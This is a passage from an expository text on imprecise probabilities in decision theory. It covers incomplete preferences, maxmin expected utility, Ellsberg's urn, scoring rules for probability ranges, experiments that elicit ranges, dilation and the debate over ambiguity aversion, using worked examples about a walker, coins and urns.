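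### Giving up completeness

A person with a set of probabilities may be unable to rank two acts, because one has the higher expected utility under some members of the set and the other under the rest. Savage considered allowing this in 1954, because a person may feel undecided between two acts and not want to call that indifference. He guessed that the idea would prove "a blind alley", losing much of the theory's power for little or no gain in realism, but he added that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle the question.

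Aumann published a theory of utility without completeness in 1962, and the economist Truman Bewley later applied the idea to unknown probabilities. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) gives a more general version of Bewley's result. In its framework, an act yields a lottery with known chances in each state, rather than a fixed consequence, so acts can be mixed. In each state, the mixture αf + (1 − α)h yields f's lottery with chance α and h's with chance 1 − α.

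The axiom that does the work of the sure-thing principle here is independence. For all acts f, g and h, and any α strictly between 0 and 1,

f ≽ g if and only if αf + (1 − α)h ≽ αg + (1 − α)h.

Gilboa and colleagues keep independence and transitivity, along with some milder conditions, but require completeness only for constant acts. The person must know how much she likes each consequence, so any indecision comes from uncertainty about the state. They prove that there are then a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability measures such that

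f ≽ g if and only if E[u(f)] ≥ E[u(g)] under every measure in C.

The set C is unique, as Savage's single measure is. Dropping completeness leaves a theorem about as tidy as his own, so his guess was too pessimistic about the mathematics.

Suppose the walker's set for rain contains every probability from 0.3 to 0.6, and her utility is proportional to money. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains has an expected payment of between $30 and $60. She likes the ticket at least as much as $30, and she likes $60 at least as much as the ticket. She cannot rank the ticket against $45, which is better if the probability is 0.3 and worse if it is 0.6. She still cannot rank them if the $45 is raised to $46. By Savage's test, she is therefore not indifferent between the ticket and $45, because if she were, the extra dollar would make her prefer the money.

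She can decide whether to take her umbrella using the same set, because every probability in it is above her threshold of 0.25. She could not have decided this way if the set had run from 0.2 to 0.5.

In 1995, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane let the utilities vary too. Their theory represents a person by a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability measure and a utility function. The walker's earlier choice to take her umbrella shows why pairs are needed. If being soaked has a utility of 0 for her, the choice is compatible with a probability of 0.3. If being soaked has a utility of 5, the choice is compatible with 0.7 but not with 0.3. Separate lists of the possible probabilities and the possible utilities would not show which probabilities go with which utilities.

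### One price for buying and another for selling

The bounds also have a meaning in terms of bets. De Finetti asked for a single price at which a person would either buy or sell a ticket. In 1961 Smith, a statistician at University College London, allowed the two prices to differ, and Peter Walley later developed the idea into a general theory. With the set from 0.3 to 0.6, the walker's prices are these:

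| The ticket pays $100 if | She will buy at up to | She will sell from |
|---|---|---|
| It rains | $30 | $60 |
| It stays dry | $40 | $70 |

She need not trade at a price between these two. The prices for rain and dry weather are connected, because selling the rain ticket for $60 has the same result as buying the dry-weather ticket for $40. Either way, she gains $60 if it stays dry and loses $40 if it rains.

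De Finetti's argument from sure loss does not count against her. The two tickets together are certain to pay $100. She will sell the pair for $130 and buy it for $70, so no one can profit by trading the pair with her. If she had to sell at her buying prices, someone could buy both tickets for $70 and be certain to collect $100. Avoiding a sure loss therefore requires a person to have a single probability only if she must also be willing to take either side of every bet at one price.

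### Two coins

Another reason for using sets comes from an example of Schmeidler's in *Rationality of Belief*. Someone has tossed her own coin 1,000 times and got 500 heads. A stranger then hands her a second coin, about which she knows nothing. She gives heads on her own coin a probability of one half because of those tosses. Symmetry suggests one half for the stranger's coin too, but only because she has no reason to favour either side. Schmeidler felt uneasy that a single probability for the next toss would be the same for both coins despite this difference.

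A Bayesian can reply that the difference appears when she learns more. Suppose that, before any tosses, she has a uniform prior over each coin's chance of landing heads. If each coin now lands heads ten times in a row, her probability of another head rises only to about 0.505 for her own coin but to about 0.92 for the stranger's. Her overall opinion therefore reflects how much evidence she has about each coin. *Rationality of Belief* answers that she would still have to justify a prior over this larger description of the problem. The uniform prior for the stranger's coin is also chosen in ignorance.

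The Bayesian reply doesn't explain why someone would rather bet on her own coin now. If she assigns a single probability of one half to heads on each coin, she must be indifferent between them. A set of probabilities lets her assign 0.5 to heads on her own coin and the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7 to heads on the stranger's. But the rule that requires agreement across the whole set doesn't rank the two bets, so it can't explain a definite preference either.

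### Judging an act by its worst expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that does rank the two bets. It restores completeness and values each act at

V(f) = the lowest value of E[u(f)] under any measure in C.

The person chooses the act with the highest V, a rule economists call maxmin expected utility. A $100 bet on either side of the known coin is worth $50, and the same bet on either side of the unknown coin is worth $30. For the walker, whose probabilities of rain run from 0.3 to 0.6, the ticket on rain is worth $30 and the ticket on dry weather is worth $40, although the two together are worth $100.

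The rule violates independence. Someone who uses it is indifferent between betting on heads and betting on tails with the stranger's coin. If we mix the bet on heads half and half with itself, it is still a bet on heads, worth $30 to her. If we mix the bet on tails half and half with the bet on heads, she has a one-half chance of $100 whichever way the coin lands, so the mixture is worth $50. Independence would require her to be indifferent between the two mixtures, but she prefers the second because her chance of winning no longer depends on the stranger's coin.

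Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when h is a constant act. Such an act is the same in every state, so mixing with it cannot provide this kind of protection. They also require uncertainty aversion, which means that a person who is indifferent between f and g likes an even mixture of them at least as much as either. As Gilboa and colleagues restate the theorem, a person must use the maxmin rule with a unique set C if her preferences are complete and transitive and meet both these conditions and the milder ones.

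The milder conditions include monotonicity, which requires the person to rank one act at least as high as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state. The person still avoids plainly foolish choices, but gives up part of what P2 was meant to guarantee.

### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's best-known example shows what that part is. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and a person chooses first between bets I and II and then between bets III and IV:

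| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | $33.33 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 to $66.67 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | $33.33 to $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | $66.67 |

Most people choose I over II and IV over III. If they had a single probability measure P, the first choice would mean that P(red) is greater than P(black). The second would mean that P(black) + P(yellow) is greater than P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) would be greater than P(red). No measure satisfies both inequalities. Changing the utility of $100 does not remove the contradiction, because every bet uses the same two prizes.

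The choices also violate P2. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and replacing that shared $0 with a shared $100 turns them into III and IV. Anyone who prefers I to II should therefore prefer III to IV.

The maxmin rule produces the usual choices if the set contains every division of the 60 balls. The lowest expected payments are $33.33 for I, zero for II, $33.33 for III and $66.67 for IV. Ellsberg wrote in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that many people in such situations do not expect the worst, but choose as if it were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. His own rule, which is less extreme than maxmin, averages an act's expected utility under the person's best estimate with its lowest expected utility. The more confident the person is in the estimate, the more weight it gets. If the best estimate is 30 balls of each colour and the two weights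 are equal, the four bets are worth $33.33, $16.67, $50 and $66.67, which again gives the usual choices.

On Levi's account, people can make these choices without violating the sure-thing principle. He calls an option E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one probability in the set. Bets I and II are both E-admissible, and so are III and IV, so expected utility does not decide either choice. A person may then decide by taking the bet with the better worst case. Taking bet I for this reason does not express the kind of preference for I over II that P2 restricts. If someone offers both choices together, the reason for the usual pattern disappears, because I with IV pays exactly $100 whatever the colour, and so does II with III.

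If we accept this defence, however, an observer can no longer treat a choice as evidence of a preference, which was the starting point of Savage's method.

Howard Raiffa, a statistician at Harvard who defended Savage's axioms, had a more direct objection. Suppose a fair coin decides which bet a person gets. The first package gives bet I on heads and bet IV on tails, and the second gives bet II on heads and bet III on tails. Someone who prefers I to II and IV to III should apparently prefer the first package. But both packages give a one-half chance of $100 whatever colour the ball is, so they are the same. This is a strong argument for anyone who accepts independence. Someone who uses the maxmin rule can answer that she chose bets I and IV to avoid the uncertainty about black and yellow, which the coin has removed.

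Savage did not publish a reply to Ellsberg. Ellsberg reported that Savage, when tested, had made choices that violated the axioms and, after reflection, had stood by those choices. In a letter to de Finetti in 1962, Savage wrote that there might be "a grain of truth" in Ellsberg's argument, but that he found it hard to think clearly about the subject. The following year, he told the economist William Fellner, who had raised a similar objection, that he was dissatisfied with some of his own assumptions but did not know how to build a mathematical theory on more realistic ones. He hoped he would recognise a better system if somebody produced one. The theorems of Bewley and of Gilboa and Schmeidler are the kind of result he was asking for, though he died long before either appeared.

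### Joining the two rules

A person may want to apply the cautious first rule to what she can justify, but still have to make a decision. Gilboa and colleagues therefore describe her by two rankings. The first contains her objectively rational preferences, which she can convince any reasonable person are right. The second contains her subjectively rational preferences, which nobody can convince her are wrong. They compare the first to criminal law, where a court convicts only if guilt is established beyond reasonable doubt, and the second to civil law, where the court has to find for one side even if the evidence is weak.

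The objectively rational ranking may be incomplete and follows the unanimity rule. The subjectively rational ranking is complete. Two further axioms connect them:

- Consistency: if f is at least as good as g in the objective ranking, it is also at least as good in the subjective one.
- Caution: if an act g is *not* objectively at least as good as a constant act f, then f is at least as good as g in the subjective ranking.

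The walker's ticket on rain shows how these axioms work together. The ticket is at least as good as $30 under every probability from 0.3 to 0.6, so by Consistency it must be worth at least $30 to her when she decides. If p is 0.3, its expected payment is only $30, so it is not at least as good as $30.01 under every probability. By Caution, she must then like $30.01 at least as much as the ticket. The same holds for any amount above $30, so the ticket is worth exactly $30 to her, which is its lowest expected payment. Gilboa and colleagues prove that, in general, a person who satisfies these axioms uses the maxmin rule with the same set of probabilities that determines what she can justify.

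Consistency is hard to reject because it only prevents her from acting against conclusions she has already accepted as proved. Caution is much more demanding, as Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose there are 1,000 states and she has no information about any of them, so her set contains every probability measure. Someone offers her a ticket that pays $100 in 999 of the states and costs her a cent in the last. Caution requires her to turn it down, because one measure in the set puts all the probability on the last state.

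Without Caution, she could value the ticket on rain at anything from $30 to $60 when she decides. She could also choose one probability from her set, say 0.45, and maximise expected utility from then on. Her choices would then satisfy Consistency and meet Savage's standard of coherence. This version seems closest to what many careful people do when they have to name a number. It also distinguishes the range from 0.3 to 0.6, which she could defend to somebody else, from her choice of 0.45 within it, which she could not.

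The set that fits her choices need not be the set she has in mind, however. Suppose another walker thinks that any probability of rain from 0.1 to 0.8 is possible and has a best estimate of 0.45. She follows Ellsberg's rule, with a weight of 4/7 on the estimate and 3/7 on the worst case. The ticket on rain is then worth

4/7 × $45 + 3/7 × $10 = $30,

and the ticket on dry weather is worth 4/7 × $55 + 3/7 × $20 = $40. These are the values that the maxmin rule gives with the set from 0.3 to 0.6. An observer who sees only what the two women would accept for their tickets cannot tell whether he has found a narrow range of opinion with an extreme dislike of uncertainty, or a wide range with a milder one.

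## Are sets of probabilities any easier to determine, and what do they cost?

A walker who puts the probability of rain somewhere from 0.3 to 0.6 doesn't have to choose between 0.41 and 0.42, but she does have to choose where the range starts and ends. If she couldn't decide between 0.41 and 0.42, she may find it just as hard to decide whether the range should start at 0.29 or 0.30.

### Where does the range end?

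The theorems about sets make this problem worse, because they give each person a unique set with exact limits. Under the unanimity rule, the walker must know the exact price at which she stops being sure she prefers the ticket on rain to the money. Under the maxmin rule, the ticket must be worth exactly $30 to her, which is as demanding as Savage's requirement that it be worth exactly $45.

One reply is that someone who cannot find the narrowest range she believes in can safely name a wider one. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) points out that a person who names separate buying and selling prices stays coherent if she offers to buy for less than she would actually pay. But a wider range settles fewer decisions. If the walker widened her range to 0.2 to 0.7, it would no longer lie wholly above 0.25, her threshold for taking the umbrella.

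Checking forecasts against the weather doesn't discourage excessive caution either. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) counts a series of ranges as calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower limits and the sum of the upper limits. Ten daily forecasts of 0.3 to 0.6 for rain pass this test if it rains on three to six of the days, but ten forecasts of 0 to 1 pass however many days it rains.

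Another reply is that the set can itself be vague. The walker might say "from about 0.3 to about 0.6". This is honest and usually harmless, since the umbrella decision is the same whether "about 0.3" means 0.28 or 0.32. The vagueness matters only when the threshold for a decision falls in the unclear region around an endpoint. If she then tries to give that region exact limits, she has the same problem determining those limits, much as Savage saw no obvious place to stop when assigning probabilities to probabilities.

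The best reply is that she can build the set from the few comparisons she is sure of, as Suppes did with random digits. If she is sure only that rain is more probable than drawing one of three given digits and less probable than drawing one of six, her range is 0.3 to 0.6, and she never has to look for exact endpoints. Alon and Lehrer (2012), in *Subjective multi-prior probability*, formalize this idea. They start from an incomplete ranking of events and prove under what conditions some set of probability measures represents it, so that one event ranks at least as high as another exactly when every measure in the set makes it at least as probable.

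The walker can answer every question this involves. The drawback is that the range depends on which comparisons she has considered. If she had thought about two-digit numbers instead of digits, she might have arrived at 0.33 to 0.56. The set's limits therefore reflect only the judgements she has made so far.

### Why no ordinary score rewards an honest range

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster with an exact probability a reason to report it. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in the 2011 paper and a 2012 journal version that no such rule exists for ranges. If a rule assigns a single penalty that varies continuously with the report, it cannot give every forecaster, whether she holds a range or an exact probability, a strict reason to report her true opinion.

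A natural attempt at such a rule goes wrong in an instructive way. Suppose we score a range by whichever end turns out better, using the quadratic rule. A report of 0.25 to 0.75 then costs 0.25² = 0.0625 whether it rains or not. But a report of 0 to 1 costs nothing, so everyone would make it. We therefore have to charge for width:

| Charge for the width of the range | Cost of reporting 0.25 to 0.75 | Cost of reporting exactly 0.5 | Who has a reason to lie |
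|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the width | 0.5625 | 0.25 | A forecaster who holds the range |
| 0.3 times the width | 0.2125 | 0.25 | A forecaster who believes exactly 0.5 |
| 0.375 times the width | 0.25 | 0.25 | Neither, but neither has a reason to be honest |

Every other way of scoring ranges has the same problem. Suppose the penalty for reporting a range is *a* if it rains and *b* if it stays dry, while the penalties for reporting an exact probability r of rain are (1 − r)² and r². If √a + √b is at least 1, some exact report has a penalty no larger than the range's in either case, so a forecaster who holds the range has no need to report it. If √a + √b is less than 1, some exact report has a larger penalty than the range in both cases, so a forecaster who holds that exact probability would do better to claim the range. Other continuous rules have different penalty formulas, but one of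 these two results still holds.

The result also matters to philosophers who judge beliefs by their accuracy. James Joyce had argued both that degrees of belief are rational because of their closeness to the truth and that a set of probabilities models belief better than a single probability does. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that these two views are incompatible.

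Seidenfeld and colleagues found that using two scores is one way around their own result. The first score gives a forecast of x a penalty of (1 − x)² if it rains and 1 + x² if it stays dry. The extra 1 makes dry weather the bad outcome, so a forecaster who follows the maxmin rule evaluates each forecast using the lowest probability of rain in her set. If that is 0.3, her worst expected penalty is 1 + x² − 0.6x, which is smallest at x = 0.3. The second score adds the 1 to the penalty for rain instead, so her best forecast is the highest probability in her set.

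Adding the two scores removes the incentive to report honestly. A forecaster whose range is 0 to 1 would receive a penalty of 2 for reporting it honestly and only 1.5 for reporting exactly 0.5. The second score must therefore be used only to break ties in the first, and monetary payments cannot implement that rule.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, use an ordinary proper scoring rule and ask which forecasts a person would consider acceptable under it. The answer depends on how she makes decisions. Suppose she trusts two experts equally, one of whom gives rain a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.6, and her set contains only these two numbers. If she accepts every forecast that is best under at least one probability in her set, she will name 0.3 and 0.6. If she rejects a forecast only when another is better under both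 probabilities, she will name everything from 0.3 to 0.6. If she uses the maxmin rule, she will name only 0.5, because under the quadratic scoring rule that forecast receives a penalty of 0.25 whether or not it rains. The first decision rule recovers her set exactly, but only one forecast can earn a score, so she has to report the rest without any reward for doing so.

A forecaster with a range of probabilities can't say which of two reports has the better expected score, because the answer depends on which probability in the range she uses. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, therefore have the person who will use the forecast help her decide. He pays her a share of what he gains, as Savage suggested, and tells her how he will turn her range into a single number. If he always took the midpoint, she could report 0.45 instead of 0.3 to 0.6 and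 he would use the same number. So he takes a weighted average of the two ends, drawing the weights at random after she reports and telling her beforehand only how he will draw them. A false range would then give him the wrong number for most draws.

Singh and colleagues prove that this gives the forecaster a strict reason to be honest, provided she judges her own prospects with the same weights he draws, which is a large assumption. A forecaster who had privately settled on 0.45 for deciding what to report would report 0.45.

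This work is still some way from practice. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) describes the scoring proposal closest to its subject as mainly theoretical, without a full procedure for finding the right rule. The paper's own procedure instead addresses how much caution the user of a prediction wants.

### Separating belief from dislike of ambiguity

Bets can reveal a range if we can separate it from the person's ambiguity attitude, meaning how far her choices lean towards the worst or the best probability in her set. Abdellaoui, Colo and Hill (2026), in *Eliciting Multiple Prior Beliefs*, show how an ordinary matching probability mixes the two. On a common model, it equals

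α × (lower probability) + (1 − α) × (upper probability),

where α measures the person's aversion to ambiguity and α = 1 gives the maxmin rule.

Suppose a bag contains yellow and green chips in unknown proportions, and a woman's matching probabilities are 0.66 for yellow and 0.26 for green. These are consistent with a range for yellow of 0.5 to 0.9 with α = 0.6, but also with a range of 0.65 to 0.75 with α = 0.9. The midpoint must be 0.7, but her answers don't determine the width. The two matching probabilities fall short of 1 by 0.08, which equals (2α − 1) times the width, so a wide range with a mild aversion to ambiguity can produce the same matching probabilities as a narrow range with a strong one.

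The remedy is to compare the bag with an urn whose contents are also partly unknown. Suppose the woman knows only that the urn holds 100 balls, each red or blue, with at least 50 red and at least 10 blue. The probability of red is then between 0.5 and 0.9. If she is indifferent between betting on yellow and on red, and also between betting on green and on blue, her range for yellow must be 0.5 to 0.9. Her attitude to ambiguity does not change this result, because it affects both sides of each comparison equally. If her range for yellow were instead 0.65 to 0.75, with α = 0.9, the bet on red would be worth only 0.54 to her, and she would prefer to bet on yellow.

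Abdellaoui and colleagues tried this with 101 students in Paris, who saw the results of 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws from each bag. Each student's range came from choices for some bags and from simply stating it for others. The median widths were:

| Earlier draws | Half green, from choices | Half green, stated | A quarter green, from choices | A quarter green, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
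| 20 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The ranges inferred from choices narrowed sharply as the evidence grew, as they should, while the stated ranges narrowed much less. The average width was above zero for all but two of the students. In 80 per cent of cases, the range inferred from choices contained the probability that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would have reached. In a second experiment, on winter temperatures, the median α was 0.80, a fairly strong aversion to ambiguity.

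The payment gives students a reason to be honest only if they treat each choice separately. Someone who worked out how their report determines which choices might count would do best to report 0 to 0, 0 to 1 or 1 to 1. Only one of the 233 students in the three experiments did so for more than half of the events. The method seems sound for people who can rank all the bets.

But it doesn't solve the boundary problem. The students had to find two switching points, each to the nearest hundredth, and had to choose even when they could not rank a bet on the bag against a bet on the urn. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) comes closer to accounting for this hesitation by designing payments that measure how incomplete someone's beliefs are.

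Simpler methods make stronger assumptions. One family of indices needs only matching probabilities, but it can recover a person's set only if the set mixes a single probability measure with all possible measures in a fixed proportion. Every event then has a range of the same width. When Abdellaoui and colleagues asked 52 business students about marks in their entrance exams, the widths differed between events, so the assumption failed. It may have held for winter temperatures in Paris, where the indices gave an α of 0.82. *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) lets people divide a stake between bets at different odds. If someone divides the stake at several of these odds, the method uses those choices to find their ranges. It cannot find the width of the range for someone who likes ambiguity.

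A further problem arises if attitudes change with circumstances. In the smooth model of ambiguity, a person gives weights to several probability measures, works out her expected utility under each, and averages the results after applying a curve φ. Suppose she thinks the stranger's coin equally likely to have a 0.3 or a 0.7 chance of heads, and φ is the square root. If her utility is proportional to money, a $100 bet on heads is worth

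(½√30 + ½√70)² ≈ $47.9

to her, rather than $50. The curve prevents the two levels of probability from collapsing into one, as Woodbury had shown they otherwise would. But more extreme chances with a flatter curve could also give $47.9.

Experiments suggest that people avoid ambiguity less as they become better off. Ozbek (2026), in *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*, asks whether they see less ambiguity or only dislike it less. His method requires states that show which measure was correct, so in the coin example they would have to include the coin's bias. If the chance of heads is 0.7 for one kind of coin, a gain of 3 units of utility on heads offsets a loss of 7 on tails, and such trades reveal the chances for that kind. Trades between different kinds of coin then reveal the weights and the local shape of φ. But Ozbek finds that the model's φ can differ between levels of wealth without any corresponding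 change in attitude that choices could reveal.

### Two bets that guarantee five dollars

Even a well-measured range may lead to poor decisions. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, opposes the view, held by Walley among others, that a lack of evidence should leave beliefs indeterminate. Suppose that somebody offers a woman two bets on the stranger's coin, one straight after the other:

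| | Heads | Tails | Expected gain if heads has probability 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | −$10 | +$15 | −$2.50 to +$7.50 |
| Second bet | +$15 | −$10 | −$2.50 to +$7.50 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

Each bet could be unfavourable on its own, so she may refuse both and turn down a guaranteed $5. Nobody with a single probability would refuse both, because the first bet is favourable if the probability of heads is below 0.6 and the second if it is above 0.4. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities.

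If she uses the maxmin rule and knows that both bets are coming, she can avoid the mistake by thinking ahead. Once she has accepted the first bet, adding the second raises her worst case from −$2.50 to $5, so she will accept it. If she refuses the first, she will refuse the second too and end up with nothing, so she should accept the first.

The unanimity rule is harder to defend, because it ranks neither bet against refusing. We could forbid any series of choices that is certain to do worse than another. But then she would have to accept the second bet if she had refused the first, while another woman with the same opinions who was offered only the second could refuse it. The two women face identical prospects, so it is odd if only one may refuse.

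*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) replies that Elga's principles of rationality are too strong, and that people with sets of probabilities can make reasonable series of decisions without following those principles. *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences* (Sud, 2013) finds an acceptable rule that handles the two bets correctly, but also constructs a more elaborate series of bets that is harder to handle. The two bets therefore show that people with sets of probabilities, unlike people with single probabilities, need a rule for planning as well as a rule for choosing.

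### When learning widens a range

New information can turn an exact probability into a range, an effect called dilation. Suppose the woman has a ticket that pays $100 if her own well-tested coin lands heads. She gives heads a probability of 0.5. Somebody tosses her coin and the stranger's, hides both, and tells her only whether they match.

If the stranger's coin lands heads with probability q, and they match, the probability of heads on her own coin becomes

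0.5q / (0.5q + 0.5(1 − q)) = q.

If they differ, it becomes 1 − q. Her range for q is 0.3 to 0.7, so she knows before she hears the message that either one will change her opinion about her own coin from exactly 0.5 to the range 0.3 to 0.7. This could not happen with a single probability. If q were 0.6, a match would raise her probability to 0.6 and a mismatch would lower it to 0.4, and the average would still be 0.5.

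Dilation can make information unwelcome. Under the maxmin rule, her ticket is worth $50 before the message and $30 after it. If she knows that someone will offer her $40 for the ticket after the message, she can foresee accepting a price she would refuse now. By her present standards, it would be worth paying up to $10 not to hear the message.

Defenders of sets can reply that the wider range is correct. Once she knows that the coins match, "my coin landed heads" and "the stranger's coin landed heads" are true or false together, so if 0.3 to 0.7 is the right opinion about one, it is the right opinion about the other. This is a good answer to the charge that she has lost information, but it doesn't help her with the ticket unless she resolves in advance to keep it and later acts on a probability she no longer holds.

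### Is ambiguity aversion a mistake?

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein made such problems central to their 2009 article *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, in which they argue that Ellsberg's choices are errors that theorists should not try to rationalise. Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, illustrates their objection. Suppose somebody draws a ball and will say whether it is yellow before the bettor chooses between red and black.

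The usual preferences favour a plan to bet on red if a yellow ball pays nothing, and a plan to bet on black if it pays $100. Once the person learns that the ball is not yellow, the choice is the same in both cases, between winning $100 if it is red and winning $100 if it is black. Someone who keeps to both plans lets that choice depend on a prize that is no longer available, which resembles the sunk cost fallacy. Someone who bets on red in both cases abandons the second plan, and might have paid to avoid learning that the ball wasn't yellow.

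Al-Najjar and Weinstein also object that the sets in these theories mix beliefs with tastes, so they should not be called beliefs. They explain Ellsberg's choices as a sensible habit that people misapply. Outside a laboratory, someone who offers a bet on unknown odds often knows more about them than we do, so it is wise to decline.

The same journal printed several answers. Marciano Siniscalchi replied that a person can foresee a change of mind and plan around it, which makes avoiding information a reasonable precaution. Klaus Nehring agreed that ambiguity aversion does not justify Ellsberg's choices, but proposed that a rational person should look for decisions that hold up under many probabilities, even if those decisions are not always consistent with one another. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler's defence of violating Savage's axioms appeared alongside them. Formenti (2026) maintains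 in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* that Ellsberg's choices are defensible at least when the stakes are high enough.

The partly known urns partly answer the complaint about tastes, since they separate a person's range from her α, but they don't rule out habit as an explanation. The students' ranges narrowed as they saw more draws, which looks like a response to evidence, but more draws would also reassure a student who suspected a trick. The objection about plans is stronger. Siniscalchi explains how people can plan around their own changes of mind, but those who follow his approach will sometimes refuse free information. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a good reason to prefer a single probability.

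### Ranges that never narrow

Someone who knows nothing about a question and starts with every possible prior, so as not to favour any of them, may learn nothing from evidence, a problem called inertia. Suppose that, instead of one beta prior like those of the hopeful and doubtful gardeners, another gardener has a set containing every beta prior. After y of n seeds have germinated, her probabilities for the next seed are the values of (a + y)/(a + b + n) for every positive a and b. Even after 600 of 1,000 seeds have germinated, she can get as close as she likes to 1 by choosing a large enough a, or to 0 by choosing a large enough b, so her range is as wide as it was before she planted anything.

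She can avoid this by leaving out the most stubborn priors. Walley's solution is to fix the total a + b at some number s. Her range then runs from y/(n + s) to (y + s)/(n + s):

| s | Before any trials | After 6 of 10 germinate | After 600 of 1,000 germinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.599 to 0.601 |
| 10 | 0 to 1 | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.594 to 0.604 |
| 1,000 | 0 to 1 | 0.006 to 0.996 | 0.30 to 0.80 |

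She begins with complete ignorance about the next seed and still learns from the trials. But she has to choose s, and after ten seeds the choice matters a lot. The width of her range is s/(n + s), so s is the number of seeds she would need to see for the width to fall to one half. She may find this easier to judge than the probability that a seed will germinate, but she still has to judge it before she has any evidence. Bob also has to choose s for war in Asia, but he has hardly any comparable periods to count, and his range would stay wide for any s much larger than the number he has.
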